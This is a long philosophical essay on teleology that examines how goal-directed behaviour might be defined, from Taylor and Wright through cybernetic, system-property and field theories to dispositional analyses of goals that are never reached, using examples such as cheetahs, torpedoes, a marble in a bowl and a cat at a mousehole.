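Charles Taylor, a Canadian philosopher, argued in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964) that explanations by goals could have laws of their own. On the definition Stout quotes, such a law makes an event depend on its being required for some end. One such law might be that the cheetah turns left whenever catching its prey requires a left turn. The law does not mention any particular sight or sound, since many different things might make a left turn necessary.

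In 1967 Denis Noble published an objection, which he recalls in a 2022 article in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy. He thought Taylor's view allowed for a difference at the level of behaviour and goals without a corresponding difference at the physical level. He called this a gap in the mapping between the levels, and as a physiologist he found it hard to accept. Whenever catching the gazelle requires a left turn, for example, the cheetah's body and surroundings are in some physical state, and whenever it requires a right turn, they are in a different one. So a physical condition always accompanies the requirement, and it seems we could state a law in terms of that condition and leave out the goal.

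Taylor replied that there need not be any gap. Suppose that every behavioural state in a series (B1, B2, B3 and so on) has a matching neural state (E1, E2, E3 and so on). The E series may still show no order that would explain the behaviour, whereas the B series makes sense straight away. For example, the physical conditions that precede the cheetah's left turns might have nothing in common except that, in each of them, the cheetah must turn left to catch its prey. We could list these conditions accurately, but we could not use the list to predict what the cheetah would do in a situation that was not on it.

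This is a good reply if the lower level is disordered, but sometimes it isn't. The steering rule that fitted most of the gyrfalcons' flights describes a simple pattern in how a falcon steers in open air, without referring to what a catch requires. But the rule gives only the rate of turn, so it doesn't cover a falcon's decision to start or abandon a chase. Taylor's case is also stronger when we compare different species. Fulda points out that amoebae chase smaller organisms, and white blood cells chase bacteria, by means very unlike a cheetah's. If these chases share a pattern, it's unlikely to be in their physical details.

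Noble also responded that Taylor had turned an empirical question into a conceptual one. Both sides could now agree on all the correlations and still disagree about which series counted as an explanation. This objection seems only partly right. We can investigate how disordered the physical series is, as the falcon study did for one kind of movement. But we would still have to decide how much order an explanation needs, and we can't settle that by observing more cheetahs.

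Taylor's reply also doesn't show that explanations by goals are non-causal. Nahas reports Fulda's comparison with viscosity, which physicists relate to properties such as density rather than describing each molecule. Viscosity is a higher-level property, but it still makes honey pour slowly. Noble has since moved closer to Taylor. In the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, he argues that we need higher-level explanations of organisms because the organism as a whole constrains the random motion of its molecules. He thinks Taylor was right in this sense, but he calls the higher level "genuinely causative".

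The match between the two series also needs explaining. If the physical conditions before left turns have nothing else in common, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the goal required a left turn in all of them. The obvious explanation is that cheetahs have evolved and learned to respond in ways that catch prey. This would be a causal explanation, but it would concern the history of the cheetah and its ancestors rather than the present goal.

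### Wright's causal formula

Larry Wright adapted Taylor's idea to give a definition of goal-directed behaviour. In Stout's quotation of it, a system does B for the sake of G if and only if:

- B tends to bring about G, and
- B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, attributes Wright's formula to Taylor as well, but Taylor's law uses "required for" where Wright's formula uses "tends to bring about", and the difference is important. The traveller who could cross a river by bridge, boat or ford did not need the bridge, so Taylor's law does not cover her using it. Wright's formula does, as long as she used the bridge because bridges tend to get people across.

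The second clause excludes luck. If a cheetah trips, falls to the left and lands on the gazelle, its fall brings about a catch, but it does not fall because falls of that sort bring about catches. Wright explains "because" here as "is brought about by the fact that", which sounds causal. Koons reads it causally and calls the result *higher-order causation*, in which the causal connection between turning and catching is itself among the causes of the turn.

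Nahas thinks we can also read Wright as using "bringing about" broadly, to cover both causes and goals. Wright wanted explanations by goals to identify what brought the behaviour about, but he denied that we could translate them into causal explanations. This reading puts Wright closer to Walsh than most people suppose, but it makes the formula less informative, because we would already need to understand how a goal can bring something about without being a cause.

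If we take the formula causally, it seems to include too much. Stout discusses Andrew Woodfield's example of a U-shaped tube in which water stands higher in one arm than in the other. The higher level drops, and Stout argues that it does so because dropping tends to make the levels equal. On the formula, the water would then have the goal of being level. In a similar example from Koons, ice stays in a rock crevice because it keeps the crevice open.

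Wright could reply that the water level drops because of a difference in pressure, and that the tendency to equalise the levels has nothing to do with it. But a critic could then make the same argument about the cheetah, that it turns because of nerve impulses and not because of any tendency to catch gazelles. The comparison with Romeo may be more helpful. Suppose that the pipe between the two arms rose above both water levels before coming down again. The water would then have to climb before it could become level, and it would stay where it was. So it fails the first counterfactual much as the filings do. The formula doesn't capture this difference, since it is about why one piece of behaviour occurs and not about what the system would have done instead.

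Stout and Koons propose other remedies. Stout thinks the formula leaves out justification, because a goal has to make the behaviour worth doing, and there is no reason for water to be level. Koons requires a thing's functions to support one another, as those of an organism mostly do.

Stout also objects that behaviour can occur because it serves an end without being *for* that end. Suppose that your dirty dishes are a health hazard, and this disturbs someone else so much that they threaten to kill you unless you wash up, so you do. Washing the dishes tends to remove the hazard, and this fact helped to bring about your washing them. But you washed them to avoid being killed by that person, not to remove the hazard. Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*, because the cause produces the behaviour by the wrong route.

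Deviant chains are a general problem for causal accounts of action. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, finds a stalemate between those who think that reasons are causes and their opponents. The first group cannot explain in causal terms what makes a chain deviant, and the second has difficulty with counterfactual situations. Stout, however, thinks that a causal account can solve the problem if it specifies the kind of process by which the reason leads to the action.

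### Can we vary a goal by itself?

Timing is another difficulty for the causal reading. The cheetah turns before it catches the gazelle, and it may never catch it, so the catch cannot have caused the turn. Stout answers that we explain behaviour by a general *type* of outcome, not by a particular future event. The cheetah turned because turns like this one generally lead to catches, which was already true when it turned and remains true even if it misses.

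Stout adds that whatever determines the right means must exist before the system responds. In his example, a thirsty person whose mouth is sewn up gets water by injection instead of drinking. The person's mouth is sewn up before the injection, so the future does not influence the present. Similarly, the cheetah can respond to a turn the gazelle has made, or has shown signs of making, but not to one it will make without warning.

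The selection theorist Ruth Millikan doubts that a general truth of this kind can cause anything. She would say instead that present behaviour occurs because past behaviour of the same sort had certain results. Koons replies that the tendency of one thing to bring about another is a timeless fact about how the world works, and that such facts can be part of causal explanations.

But a timeless fact is the same whichever way the gazelle goes, so it cannot explain why the cheetah turned left rather than right. The gazelle's position does differ, and that is an ordinary cause. The tendency seems better suited to explaining why cheetahs respond to gazelles in this way at all. Millikan's past cases may be enough for that, because the tendency could have affected cheetahs only through them.

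The second counterfactual raises a related problem. To find out whether one thing causes another, we would like to change the first and leave everything else as it was. But we don't seem to be able to change a goal that the cheetah hasn't reached without also changing the cheetah. We could make it seek water instead of a gazelle by making it thirsty, but thirst is a present state of its body, and we could explain the change in its behaviour by the thirst alone.

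Suppose that grass completely hides a pit between the cheetah and the gazelle. Catching the gazelle now requires going round the pit, but everything looks, sounds and smells the same as before. The cheetah runs straight on and falls in. We have changed what the goal requires without changing what the cheetah can detect, and the cheetah behaves no differently until it reaches the pit.

What a goal requires can sometimes be a cause. The gazelle's turn is clearly a cause of the cheetah's turn, even though it would have had no effect if the cheetah's eyes had been shut. Stout makes a similar point about a man called Boris, who returns a jacket because he can't afford it. Boris has to realise that he can't afford it, but Stout denies that this makes his state of mind the real explanation and his finances only an indirect one.

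Still, the gazelle affects the cheetah by reflecting light into its eyes, and the fact that a catch requires a left turn has no such effect. That fact consists in how the animals' positions and the shape of the ground relate to a catch that has not happened. A defender of the causal reading can say that these positions are causes, along with the cheetah's hunger, but then has to explain which of the cheetah's present states amount to having the goal. On Walsh's view, we can explain the turn by the goal without finding such a state. But if we can change the goal only by changing the cheetah, Fulda's proposed interventions on the goal are also interventions on ordinary causes, and they will have the same results whether or not means depend causally on goals.

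## A homing torpedo and a marble in a bowl: defining purpose by behaviour alone

We would not need to find a state of the cheetah that amounts to having a goal if we could define purpose by what anyone can observe from outside. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) attempted such a definition, for both animals and machines, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. Wiener and Bigelow had spent part of the war trying to build an anti-aircraft predictor to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. The predictor was not a success, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the work led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback.

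Their method is to study an object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings), its input (the outside events that change it) and the relations between the two, while ignoring its internal structure. They then classify behaviour in four steps:

1. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy for it, and otherwise *passive*. A thrown stone behaves passively.
2. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful. A clock is not, because its movement has no final condition, even though its maker had a purpose.
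3. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal correct it along the way. The torpedo qualifies again. A snake's strike at a frog does not, because the snake gets no further report once it has started.
4. Teleological behaviour is *predictive* if the object heads for a future position of its goal. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba merely follows the source to which it reacts.

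The correction in the third step is *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. It can be hard to detect from outside. Rosenblueth and colleagues think the snake's strike lacks it because nerve impulses would not have time to get from the eye to the muscles. But their method sets aside evidence about the inside of the snake. An observer who relied only on behaviour would have to move the frog in the middle of a strike to see whether the snake corrected its aim.

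### A loop that hits or misses

Suppose a torpedo repeatedly measures its heading error *e*, the angle between the way it is pointing and the direction of the target, and turns back by *k* times that angle. If we ignore the distance it travels in between, each correction leaves:

new error = e − ke = (1 − k)e

The table shows what happens to an initial error of 10°. A minus sign means the torpedo now points to the other side of the target.

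| k | Start | After one correction | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10° | 5° | 2.5° | 1.25° |
| 1.5 | 10° | −5° | 2.5° | −1.25° |
| 2 | 10° | −10° | 10° | −10° |
| 2.2 | 10° | −12° | 14.4° | −17.28° |

The error dies away for any *k* between 0 and 2, and grows for any *k* above 2. All four torpedoes turn towards the target at every correction, and the last one misses only because it turns too far. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that fails in the same way, and compare it with patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They still regard the patient's movement as purposeful, but it is unclear how a behavioural account can attribute goals that a system never attains.

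### Taylor's criticism and the reply

The American philosopher Richard Taylor (not Charles Taylor) thought these definitions were far too loose. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that if behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also objected that the 1943 paper never defined "correlation". He took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship, in which case almost any process ends in a correlation. A falling slate ends up on the pavement, but hitting the pavement was not its goal. Taylor suspected that we could not pick out the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

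The 1943 paper itself gives some support to this suspicion. To show that purpose is real, it appeals to our awareness of voluntary action. When we lift a glass to drink, we choose the purpose, not the particular muscle contractions. But we know this from our own experience, not by comparing outputs with inputs.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections to their paper. They asked him to imagine a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that a machine's pursuit must look different from a person's. But it doesn't show how to identify the goal, because the example states the car's purpose from the start.

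The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that purpose depended on who or what was steering. In an example that Nahas discusses, a pilot steers a ship, and we naturally attribute the purpose to the pilot rather than the ship. The pilot keeps to a course as a means to some further end, which may be the pilot's own or a commander's. An automatic steering device might move the ship in exactly the same way, but Jonas would say that replacing the pilot with the device removes the purpose and keeps only the means.

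Nahas also notes that the 1950 reply changed the classification to allow passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. This was a large concession, because the 1943 version had required purposeful objects to supply their own energy, which excluded anything that gravity or magnetism pulls into place. If a compass needle that swings back to north is purposeful, it is hard to see why a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is not.

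### Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel

Three more exact definitions followed within twenty years. Tugby calls such theories "system-property" theories because they base goal-directedness on how a system works now rather than on its history or its maker's intentions. On such theories, a weapon could have a goal that its designer did not intend, as Rosenblueth and Wiener had already pointed out.

The philosopher Richard Braithwaite concentrated on plasticity. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953), he took a system in a given initial state and considered the external conditions under which it would reach a certain outcome G. He called the set of these conditions the *variancy*:

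V = the set of all conditions f such that the system, starting in state s under f, reaches G

The behaviour is plastic with respect to G if V has more than one member. Suppose a hungry rat can enter a maze by any of eight doors and would find the food from six of them. These six starting conditions make up V, and the rat's behaviour would be more plastic if V included all eight.

V can include doors that nobody ever opens, so the definition is about possible behaviour, though the evidence is usually about actual behaviour. Braithwaite thought explanations by goals were most useful when we had learned what was in V from past successes and could not work it out from causal laws. This may be why some critics treat his theory as if it were only about past successes. Tugby quotes one of them, Lowell Nissen, who called such theories "trial and success" theories.

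Andrew Woodfield objected that we can make almost any behaviour count as plastic by describing its starting conditions finely enough. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, illustrates this with a defective rat that finds the food from only one starting position. If we count a position that differs by a single molecule as a second one, V has two members. Kodaj replies that we should describe the start and the end at the same level of detail. This solves the molecule problem, but it also means that we can't measure plasticity just by counting the members of V, because we have to judge which differences between conditions are significant.

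Gerd Sommerhoff's definition, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), concerns the match between a response and its circumstances. One of his examples is a gun that automatically tracks an aircraft. He distinguishes an earlier event that affects both the gun and its circumstances (the *coenetic variable*), the circumstances E, the response R and the later outcome G. The response is *directively correlated* with the circumstances, with respect to G, if two things are true:

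- Over some range, different values of the coenetic variable would have produced different values of both E and R.
- Each of the resulting pairs of E and R would have led to G, and mismatched pairs would not.

Suppose the shell takes five seconds to reach the aircraft's path. The aircraft's motion while the gun is tracking it is the coenetic variable, because it affects both where the aircraft goes and where the gun points. The gun has to aim 500 metres ahead of an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, and 1,000 metres ahead of one flying at 200. A gun that always aimed 500 metres ahead would hit only the slower aircraft. So a single hit can't establish directive correlation, and Sommerhoff's definition refers explicitly to possible alternatives. The definition doesn't require feedback after firing, so the shell need not be able to turn.

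Ernest Nagel's definition, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), is suited to systems that maintain a state. We divide the system into parts and describe each by a variable, so that the variables together determine whether the system is in the goal state G. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, uses Nagel's example of the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. Let *a* be the rate at which the blood gains water from drinking, less what the animal sweats, *m* the rate at which the muscles release water and *r* the rate at which the kidneys remove it. The amount stays steady when:

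a + m − r = 0

Suppose that *a* is 0 and both *m* and *r* are 2. The animal then drinks, and *a* rises to 3, a change of the kind Nagel calls a *primary variation*. If nothing else changed, the sum would be 3 and the blood would become more and more dilute. But the kidneys speed up, raising *r* to 4, and the muscles slow down, lowering *m* to 1, so the sum is 3 + 1 − 4 = 0 again. These compensating changes are *adaptive variations*. A system is *directively organised* with respect to G if, for any primary variation within a certain range, adaptive variations would keep it in G or bring it back.

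This definition also concerns possible behaviour. It covers drinks that the animal never takes, and it depends on what would have happened if the kidneys and muscles had not responded, although they always respond while the animal is healthy.

### What the marble does to the definitions

If you release a marble anywhere inside a round bowl, it will roll back and forth and come to rest at the bottom. If you push it, it will return. Its variancy includes pushes from every side that are too weak to send it over the rim. In Nagel's terms, the push is a primary variation and the change in the force on the marble is an adaptive one. In Sommerhoff's terms, the push affects both how far the marble moves and how strongly gravity pulls it back, and the two match in a way that brings the marble to the bottom. A pendulum returning to rest is similar.

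Many systems that tend towards a steady state are plastic and persistent, although nobody would think they had goals. Bedau calls this the *equilibrium problem*. Nagel warned that if we called such systems goal-directed, the term would apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that if behaviour alone defined goals, broken systems would have the wrong ones. For example, a faulty thermostat that reliably kept a bedroom at 35°C would have that temperature as its goal.

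Bedau also rejects the explanation that the marble lacks a goal because nobody cares where it ends up. There are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest no one, and a person cannot give the marble a goal by badly wanting it to reach the bottom.

Braithwaite's remarks about evidence suggest another answer, which is that we don't need to mention a goal for the marble because we can work out from mechanics where it will go. But then the difference between the marble and the rat would depend on how much we know. If we came to understand rats as well as we understand marbles, we would not usually conclude that they had never been looking for food.

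### The independence condition

Sommerhoff and Nagel both tried to exclude such cases by requiring the relevant variables to be independent, or *orthogonal*. In Nagel's version, any value of one variable at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. Sommerhoff's gun seems to satisfy this condition, because we could disconnect the tracker and point the gun anywhere, whatever the aircraft was doing. The marble doesn't seem to satisfy it, because the marble's position determines the pull of gravity along the surface. When the marble is 10° up the side of the bowl, measured from the centre of the sphere, that pull must be g × sin 10°, or about 1.7 metres per second squared.

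But when the tracker is working, the gun's aim is not independent of the aircraft either. In a system that compensates for disturbances, the response depends on the disturbance. So if the condition applies to working systems, it excludes the systems Nagel wanted to include.

Nagel's later version makes an exception for dependence that the system itself brings about. His example is the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulate a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, the arms spread and reduce the supply of steam. The engine's speed and the spread of the arms depend on each other only while the governor is connected. No law of nature links them, so if we disconnect it, any speed is compatible with any spread.

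Bedau objects that we can dismantle the bowl as well. If we slice off its sides, gravity no longer brings the marble back, so the marble's return also depended on how the system was put together. The marble's position determines the force along the surface only given the shape of the bowl, just as the engine's speed determines the spread of the arms only given the connection between them. Someone could defend Nagel by replying that on a flat table this force is always zero, so it still doesn't vary independently of position. But on surfaces of other shapes it could have many values, and on an upturned bowl it would push the marble further away. It seems arbitrary to treat the connection as part of the system and the shape of the bowl as part of the laws of nature, unless we have already decided that the engine has a goal and the marble does not.

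Bedau considers several other ways to interpret or repair the condition and finds that each either includes a system without a goal or excludes one that has a goal.

| Requirement | Problem case |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system. | A pendulum hanging from a rubber band meets this, because gravity and the local temperature both affect its swing. |
| At least two independent forces restore the system. | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet meets this. |
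| The restoring forces are also coordinated with each other. | The kidneys and muscles fail this, because each responds to the blood separately. |
| The disturbance does not cause the response simply and directly. | A pendulum meets this if its length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. |

The last case is far-fetched, but it is a good objection to the idea that goal-directedness is a matter of complexity, because we can make a pendulum as complicated as we like without giving it a goal.

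Sommerhoff's use of independence may be easier to defend than Nagel's. Sommerhoff later compared a chick pecking at a grain with a dummy that happens to peck at the same spot. The two look alike on one occasion, and we can tell them apart only by moving the grain. Michael Trestman, who revised these theories in 2012, takes independence to require this kind of contrast. It must be possible for a system to receive the same stimulus and respond differently, as a strange chick might always peck to the left of the grain. He thinks this excludes the pendulum but leaves other counterexamples.

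Trestman's revision begins by separating *explicit* goal-directedness, which requires a representation of the goal, from *implicit* goal-directedness, which is purely causal and consists in what he calls "coherent dynamical convergence". Convergence amounts to plasticity and persistence together. The marble converges too, so the revision's success depends on whether coherence, a requirement on the causal structure behind the convergence, can exclude such cases without becoming arbitrary itself.

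The separation is useful in any case. Biologists can describe the detours that *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, takes to reach its prey, even if they have not yet settled whether it pictures the prey, which mechanism guides it or how the behaviour evolved.

### Barriers in the bowl

Kodaj thinks the marble is easy to exclude without an independence condition. If we put barriers inside the bowl to make it resemble a maze, the marble will get stuck on its way down, whereas a rat in a maze would try another route. So the marble is plastic but not persistent, and lacks a goal for the same reason as James's iron filings. Kodaj excludes waterfalls on similar grounds, because water does not find its way round a dam at the top of the cliff to reach the pool below.

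This is a good way to distinguish the marble from the rat, but it seems to exclude too much. A torpedo that steers towards the sound of a ship will run into a sandbank in its path. A thermostat will not find another way to warm the room if someone turns off the boiler. If getting stuck shows that the marble lacks a goal, it should show the same about the torpedo and the thermostat.

Kodaj could reply that persistence comes in degrees, and that the torpedo has more of it than the marble. But the marble has some too, since it compensates for pushes. So we would have to decide which kinds of disturbance matter and how many of them a system must overcome. Behaviour alone doesn't determine where to draw this line, though it shows that a rat is more persistent than a torpedo.

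Bedau thinks instead that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom does no good to anyone or anything. To test this, he imagines a creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble moves just as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system, and Bedau attributes the change to the benefit to the creature. If he is right, no description of how a system moves could be enough to show that it has a goal, because the same movements can be beneficial in one case and not in another.

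The example is less decisive than it looks, because we could say that the marble has acquired a *function*, which is to help the creature balance, while the goal of balancing belongs to the creature. The marble would then be no more goal-directed than a stag's antlers. Kodaj also doubts that goals have to be connected with value. If someone counted the blades of grass in his garden for no particular reason, his counting would clearly have a goal, even if the result was neither good nor bad.

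### Fields

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, keep the older definitions of plasticity and persistence but add an explanation of how a system can have them. According to their *field theory*, a goal-directed thing moves inside a larger structure, or field, that guides it. For a homing torpedo, the field is the target ship's noise. If a current pushes the torpedo off course, it is still within the sound and can correct its heading, which makes it persistent. It can also reach the ship from any starting point within the sound, which makes it plastic.

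They apply this to many cases. A bacterium swims up a gradient of food. A dung beetle rolling its ball away from the dung pile at night uses the Milky Way to keep to a straight line, so that other beetles are less likely to steal the ball. In a developing embryo, cells release substances that form gradients across many other cells and guide what each cell becomes. A thrown ball, by contrast, does not return to its path after a gust of wind.

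The theory rightly draws attention to the external field, which a list of internal parts would leave out. McShea and Babcock point out that a sunflower's internal mechanisms turn its head but don't by themselves contain information about where the sun is. Still, a field alone doesn't determine a goal. The Milky Way would be equally useful to a beetle rolling its ball in the opposite direction, and if we reversed the connections to a torpedo's rudder, the same sound would guide it away from the ship. To know which outcome a field is guiding something towards, we also need to know how that thing responds to the field.

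Field theory doesn't clearly exclude the marble, either. Gravity acts on the marble everywhere in the bowl, and the bowl's shape directs it towards the bottom. Nahas observes that the theory's comparison of its fields with gravitational fields is deliberate. McShea and Babcock also deny that a system must be either fully teleological or not teleological at all, and that only living things can be goal-directed. They could therefore accept that the marble is slightly goal-directed.

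In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023), Babcock and McShea argue that a goal-directed system must be able to fail. A lion *tries* to catch a gazelle, they say, and the word would be out of place if lions always succeeded. But the marble can fail too, if a hard enough push sends it over the rim.

They contrast their view with that of the biologist Ernst Mayr, who did distinguish such cases. Mayr called a process *teleomatic* if it reached its end simply by following natural laws, as when a rock falls or hot iron cools. He called it *teleonomic* if a built-in program controlled it. The marble's motion is then teleomatic and the torpedo's is teleonomic, if we count the torpedo's steering rule as a program. But a program is part of a system's internal organisation, so Mayr's distinction does not define purpose by behaviour alone.

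### Is an equilibrium explanation enough?

An *equilibrium explanation*, such as Fisher's explanation of equal sex ratios, shows that a system would have ended up in the same state from many starting points. Nahas also gives the example of a ball in a bowl. We can explain why the ball comes to rest at the lowest point without knowing where it started or which path it took. This seems to explain the ball's return fully, without reference to a goal.

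However, we can explain the torpedo in the same way. In the steering loop, an error of zero is a stable equilibrium whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. Suppose the bowl is full of syrup, so that the marble creeps down without overshooting, and its distance from the bottom halves every second. If it starts 10 centimetres away, it will be 5 centimetres away after one second and 2.5 after two, the same numbers as for the torpedo with *k* = 0.5. Nahas cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's general point that behaviour under negative feedback looks the same from outside as that of an open system (one that exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings) as it tends towards equilibrium.

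The resemblance ends when *k* is greater than 2. The torpedo's swings grow because its motor supplies energy, whereas an unpushed marble can never climb higher than where it started. The 1943 requirement that purposeful behaviour be active would distinguish the two. But a candle flame, which has no more of a goal than the marble, also supplies its own energy and returns to its usual shape after a draught.

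Nahas instead contrasts the ball with a mouse heading for cheese at the bottom of the bowl. Both may reach the bottom from any side, but the mouse can switch to another goal, whereas the ball must roll down under the laws of physics. This is why the equilibrium explanation seems complete for the ball but not for the mouse, whose behaviour also depends on its goal.

The same standard would exclude the torpedo, which has a single fixed goal. Nahas accepts that devices like torpedoes and thermostats are misleading models of organisms for this reason. Someone who wants to include the torpedo but exclude the marble would have to appeal to something else, such as the sensor and rudder that make the torpedo's turns depend on the target. This may well be the right difference, but we find it by examining the torpedo's mechanism rather than its behaviour.

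## A cat at an empty mousehole: goals that are never reached

A cat crouches in front of a mousehole, and nothing comes out. We would normally say that it was trying to catch a mouse. The American philosopher Israel Scheffler used this case in *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963) against Braithwaite's definition of purpose, which identifies a goal by the outcome that behaviour reaches under various conditions. The cat has caught nothing, so no outcome identifies a mouse as its goal. A cat waiting for a bird or a bowl of cream could crouch in exactly the same way.

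Scheffler's case combines two problems. The first is that behaviour can fail to reach its goal. Nissen complained that definitions like Braithwaite's make no provision for such failures, although they are common. A homing missile, for example, may follow a decoy and miss the aircraft. The second is that the goal may not be there to reach. Okasha mentions a salmon whose natal stream has dried up, and Tugby mentions scientists searching for an element they have no hope of finding. A definition that requires feedback from the goal does even worse in these cases, because a stream that no longer exists can't send the salmon signals.

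The other problem is that too many outcomes qualify as the goal. Braithwaite could allow for failure, because his variancy can include conditions that never arise. But the crouching cat would get a mouse under many conditions, and would also get cream under many, since someone might put a bowl down beside it. So the crouching is plastic with respect to both. Scheffler called this the "difficulty of multiple goals".

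This difficulty remains even when an animal succeeds, since a hawk that has caught a bat may have been after that particular bat or any bat. It is just more obvious when the animal fails, because there is then no outcome from which to infer the goal.

Tugby argues that the difficulty is not just about what we know. His baby son has sometimes cried at night without waking his parents. He could have been crying for milk, play or a cuddle. Normally we would say there was a fact about which he wanted, even if nobody ever found out. But if a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits all three equally well, nothing seems to make one answer correct.

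Okasha agrees that the goal of a process is "heavily underdetermined" by what the process actually does. He thinks no behavioural definition has managed to exclude the marble in the bowl, pick out a single goal, and allow for goals that are absent or never attained. He grants that hypothetical behaviour may help, but would rather abandon behavioural definitions and look inside the system. But Sommerhoff and Nagel had already begun to rely on hypothetical behaviour, and it is the obvious thing to try first.

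### What the cat would have done

Tugby begins with a simple definition:

The cat's crouching has the goal of catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, by persistent means if necessary.

This analysis allows for failure, because the counterfactual can be true even if no mouse ever appears. It also avoids words such as "goal" and "intention" on the right-hand side. Philosophers once defined dispositions in the same way. On such a definition, a wire is live if and only if current would flow were a conductor to touch it.

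The philosopher C. B. Martin showed in 1994 that this definition of "live" is wrong. He imagined a machine, the "electro-fink", that cuts off the power to a live wire the moment a conductor touches it. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but no current would flow if a conductor did. A *fink* is anything that removes or supplies a disposition just when that disposition is tested.

In Tugby's fink case, if a mouse appeared, the cat's owner would at that moment offer the cat some salmon, which it much prefers. The cat would lose interest in the mouse and would not catch it. So the simple definition implies that the cat is not trying to catch a mouse now, when no salmon is in sight, which is clearly false. Nissen had described similar cases by 1981, well before Martin's paper. In one, a person is trying to unlock a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock. In another,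 a person is trying to lift a heavy weight but would immediately pull a muscle.

An obvious repair is to add "and if the cat's goal did not change". But this uses the word "goal" to define what a goal is. David Lewis found a way to avoid the same circle for dispositions. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, observes that finks work by changing some property of the object that would otherwise have helped to cause the response. He therefore supposes that the object keeps this property, which he calls a *causal basis*. Slightly simplified, his definition is:

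x is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B such that, if s occurred and x kept B for long enough, s and B would together cause r.

An *intrinsic* property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings, such as the structure of the metal in a wire. The definition relies on a peculiarity of counterfactuals, which is that both of these can be true together:

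- If a mouse appeared, the cat would not stay interested in it.
- If a mouse appeared and the cat stayed interested in it, the cat would catch it.

The second describes a more remote possibility than the first, but it makes sense and is the one we need. Tugby includes a matching clause in the cat's definition, under which the cat keeps "certain psychological and physical properties" until it has had time to make the catch.

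The clause is harder to apply to the cat than to the wire. If we have to say which properties the cat keeps, the natural answer is its desire for a mouse, which makes the definition circular again. Lewis's wording avoids this by requiring only that there be *some* suitable property, which we could leave neuroscientists to identify. But a cat waiting for cream would also have some property that would lead it to catch a mouse if one appeared, because cats like both. So the clause helps when the simple definition misses a goal the cat has, but not when the definition attributes a goal the cat lacks.

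Some philosophers would reject the counterexamples instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence by Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen, who say that a wire attached to a machine that would cut the power is not disposed to conduct electricity when touched, only when touched *in the absence of the machine*. Lewis replies to this kind of defence with the example of a sorcerer who would make a certain fragile glass unbreakable if anything struck it. Apart from the sorcerer's protection, the glass is exactly like the others from the same production line. They are fragile, so it must be fragile too.

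Lewis's reply seems even stronger for goals. If two cats are exactly alike and crouching at similar holes, and the owner of one is in the next room with some salmon, it would be strange to say that only the other cat is trying to catch a mouse.

### Obstacles and imitations

An *antidote* leaves the disposition as it was but blocks its effect from outside. *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll 2017) gives Alexander Bird's example of someone who swallows poison and then takes the antidote. The poison was disposed to kill, but the antidote stops it from doing any more damage. Bird also described a uranium pile that is disposed to undergo a chain reaction above a certain mass. Boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, apparently without changing the uranium's intrinsic properties. Lewis's definition therefore implies that the pile lacks the disposition, since it could keep all these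 properties and still not react.

An antidote is easy to find in the cat's case. Suppose a sheet of clear plastic stands between the cat and the hole. If a mouse appeared, the cat would stay as interested as ever, leap at it and hit the plastic. It would not catch the mouse, although it was certainly after one.

If we try to deal with the plastic by requiring only that the cat leap *at* the mouse, we have to explain "at", because leaping at a mouse is more than leaping while a mouse is there. If we can't say that the cat leaps in order to catch the mouse, we have to say something like "it leaps in a way that would end in a catch if nothing got in the way". We would then have to define what counts as getting in the way.

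A *mimicker*, by contrast, produces the response in something that lacks the disposition. In Lewis's example, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive noise when struck, and someone nearby who hates the noise would tear the dish apart on hearing it. So the dish would break if you struck it, although it isn't fragile.

Tugby takes a matching case for goals from Douglas Ehring, who described a bird of prey that systematically misses its target and usually only wounds it. The bird acts persistently and brings about a wound, so the definition implies that its goal is to wound, but Ehring stipulates that its goal is to kill. Tugby adds that we can also treat this as a case of an antidote, for example if the prey cast odd shadows that disorientate the bird.

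A reductionist can reasonably reply to Ehring that the definition goes wrong because it covers only the result of one attack and leaves out what the bird would do next. A bird that aimed only to wound would presumably hold back from a fatal blow and leave once it had wounded its prey, whereas one that aimed to kill would strike again.

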